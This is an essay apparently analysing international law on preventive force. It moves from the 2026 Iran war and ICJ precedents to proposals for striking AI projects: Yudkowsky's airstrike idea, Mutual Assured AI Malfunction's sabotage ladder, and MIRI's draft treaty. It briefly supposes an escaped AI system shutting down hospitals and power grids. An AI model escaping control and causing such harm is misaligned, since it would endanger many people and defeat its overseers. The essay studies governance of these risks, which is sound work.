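Rubinstein wrote that the United States therefore "does not rely on a theory of imminence". But he added that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack comes before a hostile state has the weapon. This is an especially broad form of the last-window test.

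Several military lawyers agree with him about the continuing conflict. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior lawyer, thinks lawyers should judge the hostilities as a whole instead of attack by attack. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, two American law professors, argue that a right of self-defence, once triggered, lasts until the enemy loses the will or the ability to attack. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* collects these views and adds an argument that the threat from Iran was imminent. It quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said that within about eighteen months Iran would have had so many missiles and drones that it would have crossed a "line of immunity".

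Finucane replied to Rubinstein in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, objecting mainly that Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. Whether an armed conflict exists determines which rules soldiers must follow, such as the Geneva Conventions, but not who had the right to use force. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

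He also tests the factual claim that the war continued against the administration's statements. In June 2025 Trump announced the "Official END" of the war, and that October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. If it had continued, Trump would have far exceeded the sixty days that American law allows for hostilities without approval from Congress. For his third step, Rubinstein cites an official speech by his predecessor Brian Egan, which was about fighting armed groups. Egan said that a state need not reassess imminence before each attack, but he did not say that it could stop assessing necessity and proportionality.

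Finucane has the better argument, because eight months had passed without an attack that Washington could name. If a pause that long changes nothing, any two countries that have fought once may strike each other years later without showing that an attack is coming. The imminence requirement would then disappear between old enemies, where governments are most tempted to ignore it. The supporters do have a point when attacks come every few days. If the defender had to justify each reply from the beginning, the attacker could choose when to fight and when to claim the protection of peace.

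Independent reviewers could have checked some of the American claims, such as the administration's statement that diplomacy had failed. DAWN (2026), a campaign group that wrote to the General Assembly about the war, says that the Omani mediator described the talks as a breakthrough the day before the attack. Finucane reports that technical discussions were due the following week. A commission could have asked the Omanis for their notes. It could also have interviewed the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat".

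The administration did not seem eager to publicize Rubinstein's statement. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) reports that the State Department sends most of its statements to the media but only posted this one on its website. The Jerusalem Post points out that it appeared days before 1 May, the deadline for Trump to obtain Congress's approval or move to end the war. Finucane still credits the government for publishing the statement, because critics can at least answer a detailed argument.

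Waltz asked the Council to take imminence into account, but six weeks later Rubinstein said the American case did not depend on it. On Azaria's account, this shift makes it harder to read other governments' silence as acceptance of either theory.

On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It demanded that Iran stop attacking Jordan and six Gulf states, but did not mention the American and Israeli attack. Hakimi argues in *The Jus ad Bellum’s Regulatory Form* that the Council sometimes condones a military operation without formally authorising it, and that such decisions are part of the law. Resolution 2817 could be read as condoning the American and Israeli strikes in this way. Khachatryan denies that it made them lawful and attributes the omission to the veto. His explanation is more plausible, because a draft condemning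 the United States would have failed whatever the other fourteen members thought. He also thinks Iran could lawfully strike back at the forces attacking it, but that no theory of self-defence justifies striking a hotel in Dubai.

A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June both broke down. In early December 2026, the United States was blockading Iran's ports and the dispute over Hormuz was unresolved. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the US attack on Iran a "clear miscalculation", according to The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026). Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal, BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation* reports. Iran's leaders have openly discussed leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a New York Times report cited in Antena 3's *Iranul anunță că ar putea redeschide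 Strâmtoarea Ormuz în două zile*. A war meant partly to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon may therefore make that outcome more likely.

Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress to the Democrats in November, which a range of officials put down to opposition to the war, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says IAEA inspected nuclear site, US should heed public sentiment*. But voters were judging an expensive, unfinished war. They might have forgiven the same claims if the war had been short, as they largely did in 2025, and would probably have punished even a truthful government for a long one.

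### What the International Court can do

The International Court of Justice can weigh the evidence for a claim of self-defence and order the state that loses the case to pay compensation. It can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether generally, in a treaty, or for the particular case.

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. Both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general terms, the United States since 1946. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying guerrillas. In 1986 the Court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, and that El Salvador had not asked for help before the United States acted. It found that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed reparations.

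The United States had already stopped taking part in the case and withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It then vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations and American aid, dropped the claim before the Court had set an amount.

Iran got a hearing by another route, suing the United States under a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1955, when the Shah ruled. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another, and the United States had reported both operations to the Council as self-defence. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the Court put the burden of proof on the United States and found that it had not shown that Iran was responsible for either attack. The Court called the evidence that the mine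 was Iranian "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. But it awarded Iran no money, because the treaty protected only trade between the two countries and the Court found that the strikes had not interrupted any.

This is the closest any international court has come to reviewing an American Article 51 letter, and the standard was demanding enough that a list of hostile acts going back to 1979 would not meet it. But Iran cannot use the same treaty again, because the United States announced in 2018 that it was withdrawing.

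The Democratic Republic of the Congo had more success suing Uganda, which had sent troops across the border in 1998 and said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The International Court of Justice could hear the case because both states had accepted its jurisdiction. In 2005 the Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was behind the rebel attacks. Uganda's high command had set out its reasons in a document, and the Court described the security needs listed there as "essentially preventative". It held that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" of that kind. Uganda had also seized airports hundreds of kilometres from its border, which was hardly proportionate to the cross-border raids.

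The two governments then failed to agree on compensation. In 2022 the Court awarded the Congo $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for looted natural resources. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion, so the award was about 3 per cent of its claim, and it came twenty-three years after the Congo first sued. The sum was small for a war in which a great many people died, but Uganda, which had called its invasion self-defence, paid the first of five annual instalments that September.

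### Compensation after a defeat

By far the largest sum came from Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared it liable for the damage and in 1991 set up the UN Compensation Commission. The commission received about 2.7 million claims worth $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion. It paid the awards from a share of Iraq's oil export revenue, initially 30 per cent, and made the last payment in January 2022.

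This was possible because Iraq had lost the war, the permanent members agreed that it was the aggressor, and the Council already controlled its oil sales through sanctions. The commission only had to work out who had suffered what harm, not who was right. That is much easier than judging whether an attacker's fears were reasonable.

A ruling may achieve little if the body that issues it has no control over the money. Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to a claims commission when they made peace in 2000, and the commission found that Eritrea had broken the UN Charter by attacking first. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $163 million, but neither country paid.

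The first serious attempt to collect compensation from a permanent member of the Security Council concerns Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2025, more than thirty states signed a convention to create a claims commission, and the European Union was holding about €210 billion in frozen Russian central bank money. But that month European leaders chose to borrow money for Ukraine instead of raising it against those assets, partly because they feared the legal and financial consequences. Buchanan and Keohane's escrow would avoid that difficulty, because the attacker would have agreed beforehand to forfeit the money.

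### Prosecuting the leaders

After the Second World War, the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo convicted German and Japanese leaders of waging aggressive war. The victors had the defendants in custody, and no comparable trial has followed. The International Criminal Court has been able to try the crime of aggression since July 2018. The crime applies only to people who control or direct what their state does, not to ordinary soldiers, and the attack must be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter.

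The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction has wider gaps for aggression than for the other crimes it tries. It can try a soldier from a non-member state for a war crime in a member state, but it cannot try his president for ordering the invasion. Members can also opt out of its jurisdiction over aggression. The Security Council can refer any case to the court, but a permanent member can veto a referral that concerns itself or an ally. These limits are why the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin was for the deportation of Ukrainian children and not for the invasion. Some member states tried to extend the court's jurisdiction over aggression at a special session in July 2025, but the members postponed the question until 2029.

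Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, agreed in June 2025 to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Under its statute, a president cannot be tried until he leaves office. Even a delayed trial would go further than anything American or British leaders faced over Iraq.

### Which parts of the scheme already exist

Most of what Buchanan and Keohane asked for has some precedent. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have met the requirements to explain themselves but have avoided nearly all of those that impose penalties.

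| Part of the scheme | Closest existing practice | Tried against a permanent member? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract accepting review before the attack | General acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction | Yes, but the United States withdrew |
| Advance justification | Powell's presentation to the Council in 2003 | Yes, but the United States could ignore the replies |
| A report after the attack | Article 51 letters | Yes, without any regular check |
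| Review of whether claims were true and reasonable | National inquiries; the International Court | Yes: inquiries at home over Iraq, and two American defeats on self-defence in court |
| Compensation | Uganda's payments; the fund for victims of the invasion of Kuwait | Ordered in Nicaragua's case, never paid |
| Money deposited beforehand | Iran's account for American claims from 1981 | No; Europe froze Russia's assets after it invaded |
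| Limits on an unjustified occupier | None | No; over Iraq the Council did nearly the opposite |
| Penalties for wrongly opposing force | None; vetoing states only have to face a debate | No |

The bodies that made an attacker pay relied either on the attacker's defeat, as with Iraq, or on consent it had given before the dispute, as with Uganda. Nobody is likely to defeat a nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council and impose terms on it, which leaves consent. The United States gave that consent twice, in 1946 and 1955, and later withdrew it both times. A contract covering preventive force would therefore have to bar a state from withdrawing once a dispute had begun and require a third party to hold the money in advance. No permanent member has accepted such terms for its own use of force.

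## Proposals to use force against AI projects

Anyone who wants to let states destroy dangerous AI projects has to decide what the attackers should owe everyone else. The best-known early proposal, by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), left this out. In March 2023 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that all large training runs, the long computations in which AI systems learn from data, should stop worldwide, including those run by governments and armed forces. He wanted states to agree on a cap on computing power, lower it over time and track every GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI systems. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of GPUs, other states should "be willing to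 destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky said he meant destroying the data centre, even if its host threatened to use nuclear weapons. He was responding to readers who thought he was calling for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Announcing such a rule publicly would at least give the host fair warning. But Yudkowsky did not explain who would judge the intelligence about a target, or what the attackers would owe if they destroyed a weather service's supercomputer by mistake.

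He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), renewed the call in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a research group in Berkeley. The two argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at everything, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. The book's companion website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which airstrikes are a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Unlike the 2023 article, the draft gives the attacker duties. MIRI's researchers revised it in November 2025.

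### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this prospect will deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

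Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states disable a rival's AI project before it is finished. They do so because a rival that controlled a superintelligence could overpower them, and a rival that lost control of one might get everyone killed. When such sabotage amounts to force, it is preventive force.

The paper describes a ladder of escalation, which states would climb as milder measures failed:

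| Step | Example | Does it count as force under the UN Charter? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing the details of a rival's project | No |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts the training data | Usually not |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | Depends on the damage |
| Physical attack | Bombing the data centre | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI | Yes |

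In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examined the lower steps by asking whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI systems. They thought this would probably not amount to force, though it might break the separate rule against intervention if it coerced China in matters that international law leaves to each state. They also thought it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would count as an imminent armed attack, which rules out answering it with force in self-defence. If they are right, a state can do a good deal of sabotage without having to report it under Article 51, but it has no legal ground for bombing.

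Hendrycks and colleagues recommend openness about AI projects, but not about attacks on them. Rivals would make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a wider war, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a harmless data centre. The owner of a data centre would therefore have to show others what it was doing, but a state that disabled the data centre would not have to show anyone its evidence, before or afterwards. Sabotage requires some secrecy, because a government that explained how it had corrupted a rival's training data would lose the insider or software flaw it had used.

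If states do not have to convince anyone else before using force, the most frightened one decides for all of them. Suppose ten rivals can sabotage a harmless project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it intolerable. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Intelligence services share sources and rumours, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10 per cent.

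Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are mostly describing how the AI powers already stand towards one another, and that a description does not need to provide for a review board. But they also recommend that states keep MAIM working, so they need some answer to the problem of mistaken attacks. Inspections would prevent some of these attacks but would not help the owner of a data centre that a rival had already destroyed in error.

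### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, at first made up of those two countries, would govern the coalition. A Coalition Technical Body would employ the inspectors and experts.

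The parties would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed they perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second, so the largest cluster allowed outside those facilities would take four years to reach the ban's threshold.

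These limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, ten times the proposed maximum. Article II also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. If they considered using force, the five governments that fear the data centre would therefore only have to show how large the training run was, not what the developers wanted. They might infer its size from chip deliveries and electricity use. But the presumption would also cover a company training an ordinary chatbot for banks.

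### When a state may strike

Article XII allows parties to take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and on facilities that directly enable AI development. Any party may act alone, without a vote or permission, against another party or an outsider. It needs "credible evidence" that its target is carrying out prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence or "imminently intends" to do so. Scher and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But the training has to be imminent, not an attack or a disaster, so most of these strikes would be preventive.

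The draft does not define "credible", and many people found the defectors Colin Powell cited in February 2003 credible. The action must also be necessary and proportionate, and states should use it only as a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" weakens this rule a great deal. The article's case for allowing force is that threats from superintelligence are so large and fast, so an attacker could nearly always claim to be short of time, and nobody else has to agree that there is an emergency before it attacks.

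Attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the existing law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, even if the mission requires it. The limits on attackers' aims are better. A party may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military objectives, and it may not permanently occupy or annex anything. These limits would bind even an attacker whose claims all proved true, unlike the limits on occupiers in Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 scheme.

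Each Protective Action must come with a public Protective Action Statement, which has four parts:

1. It explains the protective purpose of the action.
2. It identifies the AI activities and assets under attack.
3. It states the conditions on which the action will end.
4. It commits the attacker to stop once those conditions are met.

This is an improvement on Article 51 letters. The conditions for stopping are especially useful, because reviewers could hold the attacker to them.

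But an attacker need not include any evidence in the statement. The five could announce that they had bombed the data centre to stop a prohibited training run, had hit the building and its power supply, and would end the attack once they had destroyed the chips. Even if all of this were true, nobody would know how they had learned of the run or why cutting off the electricity by other means would not have been enough. MIRI describes this as a duty to "clearly and publicly state their reasoning", but the article's four items require less than that.

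The statement is due when the action begins "or as soon as security permits", which for covert sabotage could mean never. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly created this computer worm, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, but neither government has formally acknowledged it.

A Protective Action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, someone verifies that the chips or other assets have been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The draft does not specify who certifies on the coalition's behalf. If the Technical Body does, the United States or China could apparently block a certificate that would end its own campaign, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

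Parties also promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the action meets the article's requirements, they agree not to regard it as aggression or as a justification for force. The purpose is to keep a raid on one building from starting a war. But a government that considers a raid unjustified will also think its promise does not cover that raid. The ban on reprisals can work only if somebody decides, quickly and credibly, whether the raid met the requirements. A host state outside the agreement is not bound by these promises and could claim a right to defend itself.

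Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left this implicit, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because a treaty that permits force can set conditions on it. The second reason is stronger. States would probably be tempted to attack a project they believed could kill everyone, whatever the treaty said, and if it did not mention force, they would not even have to issue a statement.

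### Complaints, inspections and remedies

Article XI lets any party complain about another. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate, and the Council can call a short-notice visit, known as a challenge inspection. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. The Council must approve every inspection unanimously, and both the complainant and the accused must approve the inspectors.

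The draft sets deadlines for the accused to reply but none for the Council. An accusation could reach the Council within a week and stay there for months. Scher and colleagues hope that the process will be fast enough for parties to await a ruling before they attack, but the draft does not require them to wait. Scher and colleagues also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

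The procedure also covers misuse of Protective Actions. If the data centre's host were a party to the agreement, it could complain about the raid, and the attackers would have five days to explain themselves. This is the closest the draft comes to making an attacker answer questions. A host outside the agreement could not complain, although Scher and colleagues expect most efforts against proliferation to target outsiders.

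Article XII requires the Council to review every Protective Action, whether or not anyone complains. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may use the remedies in Article XI. It can impose extra monitoring or restrictions on the attacker's AI activities, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions against it, or recommend Protective Actions.

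Confiscating chips is a suitable punishment for a bombing raid if the motive was to cripple a competitor, which is a likely one. A government would gain much less from destroying a foreign data centre if it then had to hand over its own chips. The limits on occupiers in the 2004 scheme serve the same purpose. Recommending Protective Actions makes less sense as a remedy, because states may use them only to prevent superintelligence. None of the listed remedies compensates the victims. If a raid killed technicians and the Council found that the data centre had never exceeded the limits, the technicians' families would have no claim under the agreement.

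### States that withdraw

A state that has agreed to let others bomb its illegal data centres could withdraw before building one, as it could under a precommitment regime. Article XV is meant to prevent this. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

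It is much less clear that the coalition would have a right to attack a state that had left the treaty. Leaving a treaty normally ends the obligations under it, so an attack could no longer rest on that state's consent, only on permission the remaining parties had given one another. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, three years after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council acted under the UN Charter, which bound North Korea as a UN member whether or not it belonged to that treaty, so the precedent supports going to the Council but not acting without it.

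Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular licences from several countries, or parties could put important facilities in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner withdrew. These resemble the escrow in the 2004 scheme, because another party controls something valuable before a dispute begins. Scher and colleagues suggest them only to discourage withdrawal, but the same arrangement could penalise an attacker if reviewers found against it.

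### The draft beside the 2004 scheme

| Question | Buchanan and Keohane's scheme (2004) | MIRI's draft agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide on a strike? | The Security Council, or a democratic coalition if the Council is blocked | Any single party |
| When must the attacker give reasons? | Before the vote | When the strike begins, or later if security requires |
| What must it present? | Evidence, and reasons why milder measures would fail | Its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping |
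| Who reviews the strike? | An impartial commission | The United States and China, at least at first |
| What do the reviewers ask? | Whether the claims were true and reasonable, and the force proportionate | Whether the strike was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted |
| What might a wrongful attacker lose? | Money held in escrow, and control of any territory it occupies | AI hardware and freedom to develop AI; it may also face sanctions |
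| What might wrongful opponents of a strike lose? | Money, or they may have to help with peacekeeping | Nothing |

The draft lets any party act alone, so it has the same weakness as MAIM, that the most frightened state decides for everyone. If four of the five governments thought the defector was lying, the fifth could still bomb the data centre. The requirement of credible evidence should prevent the least justified attacks, but the attacker judges the evidence first, and others can dispute that judgment only after the attack. UN inspectors could at least dispute Powell's claims before the invasion of Iraq.

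The larger problem is that the Executive Council does the reviewing, and each member could probably block a finding against itself. The Council's "proactive" decisions require consensus, and although the draft does not define consensus, MIRI describes the Council as governing by unanimous consensus. The draft has no rule requiring a member to abstain when it is a party to the case, although even the UN Charter has one for votes on peaceful settlement.

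If the United States bombs a data centre in a country outside the agreement, the Council cannot condemn the raid unless the United States votes to condemn itself. If the United States and China carry out the raid together, both reviewers are also attackers. If Britain, having joined the agreement, sabotages a data centre in China, one reviewer is the victim and the other is Britain's closest ally. The review works best when one small party attacks another, but the United States and China lead the world in AI and have the forces to strike almost anywhere. The Council could be the "neutral arbitrator" MIRI suggests only when neither country had much at stake.

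Making the attacker abstain would not fix this, because the council has only two members. China alone would judge an American raid, and no American government would accept that. An impartial review needs more reviewers, and the earlier If Anyone Builds It version provided them. Its Executive Council had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states elected from different regions. It decided most matters by majority and had to report on each Protective Action to a conference of all the parties. If all fifteen members voted, eight could have found against an American or Chinese attack, even if both the United States and China disagreed.

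Scher and colleagues gave up this arrangement because, they argue, power over the agreement should reflect the fact that it cannot work without the United States and China, and because a small group can change the rules faster. These are good reasons to let the two countries set limits on computing power, which might have to change within days, but much weaker reasons to let them judge their own attacks, since a review can take months without putting anyone in danger. A separate commission with a more diverse membership could review attacks without changing the rest of the agreement.

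The one advantage of the two-member Council is that rivalry between the United States and China could produce some accountability where the formal review failed. The Technical Body must give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered, so China would be well placed to notice if the United States made up a training run. China could then publish what it knew, even if the United States vetoed a finding. Rivalry would not help with a raid that both countries wanted.

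Buchanan and Keohane turned against a democratic coalition partly because it would have excluded China and caused resentment. The Council also avoids this problem by including China, but other states might resent the arrangement instead. Abecassis describes the agreement as a "defensive military coalition", and only its members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A country that stayed out could see this as an alliance of two superpowers to keep the technology for themselves, with permission to bomb competitors.

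### How far governments have come

A private group wrote the draft. The If Anyone Builds It version says that the researchers who wrote it are not policy experts, and that they did so partly because members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what would help. When Scher and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

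MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint declaration, track their own chips and share limited information. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Negotiations on verifiable limits would follow, and only the final agreement would provide for Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 understanding between the two countries as a foundation, but it restricts AI control over nuclear weapons and does not address enforcement against AI projects.

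One of the suggested first steps, the joint declaration, would rule out some of the attacks that others have proposed. The two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to try measures short of bombing first, including cutting the power to a rival's data centre with such an attack.

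## Whether accountability could make force against AI projects legitimate

Accountability alone could not make it lawful for the five governments to bomb the data centre, because the UN Charter has no exception for attackers who explain their actions. It could do more to strengthen their right to act and other countries' willingness to recognise that right. How much more depends on what the host country has agreed to and what the five governments can prove.

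Suppose the host has secretly put 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the building. At 2025 prices, they would cost about $310 million. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters of that size, but are unsure whether they can locate clusters of 1,000 chips.

### Self-defence against a training run

Article XII of the MIRI draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51. The claim fails on the strict reading of Article 51, because no attack has occurred. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* treats the 2026 attack on Iran as clearly illegal on this reading. The self-defence claim against a state hosting an AI project is weaker still, because that state has only run computers, whereas Iran had fired missiles at Israel in earlier years.

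The middle reading does not help much either, because completing training is not an attack, even though it may be only a month away. The last-window version might cover a government building the system to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, if the five had evidence of that plan, but not a company that hopes to cure diseases and earn money from subscriptions.

A lawyer for the five might answer that the attack to fear is one by the system itself. If an escaped system shut down hospitals and power grids in several countries, the damage could be grave enough to count as an armed attack, whether a person or a machine had started it. But the five would be calling that attack imminent when the system did not yet exist and no one had decided to attack. The danger is more like that of a badly run nuclear reactor near a border, where an accident could kill thousands of people in the next country.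 International law has never recognised a right to bomb unsafe reactors in self-defence.

The five have no stronger case if a private company owns the data centre. Some states claim a right to attack armed groups inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls this doctrine controversial. Even on its own terms, it applies only once the group has carried out an armed attack, so the host's refusal to regulate the company is not enough.

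### What a treaty could and could not permit

Consent is more promising. If the host had ratified MIRI's draft treaty, the five could argue that it had agreed to strikes on illegal clusters. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still holds if the state later changes its mind, as they do about precommitment regimes. The question is decisive because the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties under Article 103, and this treaty would conflict with the Charter only once the host withdrew its consent. The five would probably lose their permission as soon as the host objected to a strike.

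If the host never joined, the five have no permission at all. States can give up their own rights by treaty but not anyone else's, so an agreement among the five does not affect the host's right to be free from attack. This is a serious gap because Scher and colleagues expect their proposed agreement to deal mostly with outsiders. They suggest a halfway arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Other outsiders could accept AI inspectors in the same way, although a government that lets in inspectors has not agreed to airstrikes.

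A treaty would do more to legalise milder measures. When one state breaks a legal duty to another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that do not involve force. In their essay for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research mostly does not amount to unlawful intervention in American affairs, so it gives the United States no such justification for sabotage. But if China had promised by treaty not to exceed a training limit, exceeding it would break a duty to the other parties. They could then corrupt the training data even if that would otherwise be unlawful coercion, though the breach would not justify bombing the building.

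### The Security Council's record on AI

The strike might still be legitimate in the normative sense, as the Kosovo commission thought NATO's war was. Supporters of enforcement against AI projects could try to use Buchanan and Keohane's four-premise argument against the Security Council's exclusive legitimacy.

The first premise, that the Council has failed to authorise justified force, would then be the weakest. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It has met on the subject several times since, but no government is known to have asked it for a mandate to attack an AI project, so it has never refused one. Latvia, which held the Council's presidency in November 2026, said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and would leave that to the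 General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. This division of labour is very different from the Council's failure in Rwanda.

Supporters of enforcement could rely on a forecast instead of a record of failures, since nobody would be left to compile a record if the first failure killed everyone. Most of the leading AI projects are in the United States and China, and each country can veto UN Security Council action against its own projects.

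This is a good reply, but it supports building a new institution much better than it supports a strike. States lose little by designing an alternative to the Council, and they can drop it if the Council does better than they expected. A forecast that the Council will perform badly is therefore enough to justify designing one. If a forecast were also enough to justify bombing, any government could ignore any institution it expected to rule against it.

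The second premise, that the Council is unlikely to improve much, is stronger. The veto will remain, and the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Latvia and Greece have at least set up an informal expert group on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first meeting in November 2026. The fourth premise, that a better institution is feasible, is doubtful because the most detailed alternative, MIRI's, would let two superpowers judge their own raids. Its designers could change that, but nobody can change the fact that the Council lacks the history of failure the argument relies on.

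If the United States and China agreed to enforce a limit together, two of the Security Council's five veto holders would support enforcement. The Council could then authorize enforcement against an outsider as long as Britain, France and Russia did not veto it and it won enough other votes. In that case, the five might not need a substitute for the Council.

### Who would accept the enforcers

Neither superpower seems ready for the role. When the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of a quest for "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*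 (2026) reports that Fu also wanted stronger regulation and mechanisms for responding to emergencies, and that the French foreign minister called for an international framework. The next day Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that both their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. That might be a basis for talks, but it is far from an agreement to conduct joint air strikes.

Many other governments worry less about a runaway AI system than about being left behind. India told the Council in November that the use of new technologies in conflicts must respect sovereignty, and warned against deepening inequality, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that António Guterres complained at the same debate that developing countries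 had had little influence over technologies that would shape their economies.

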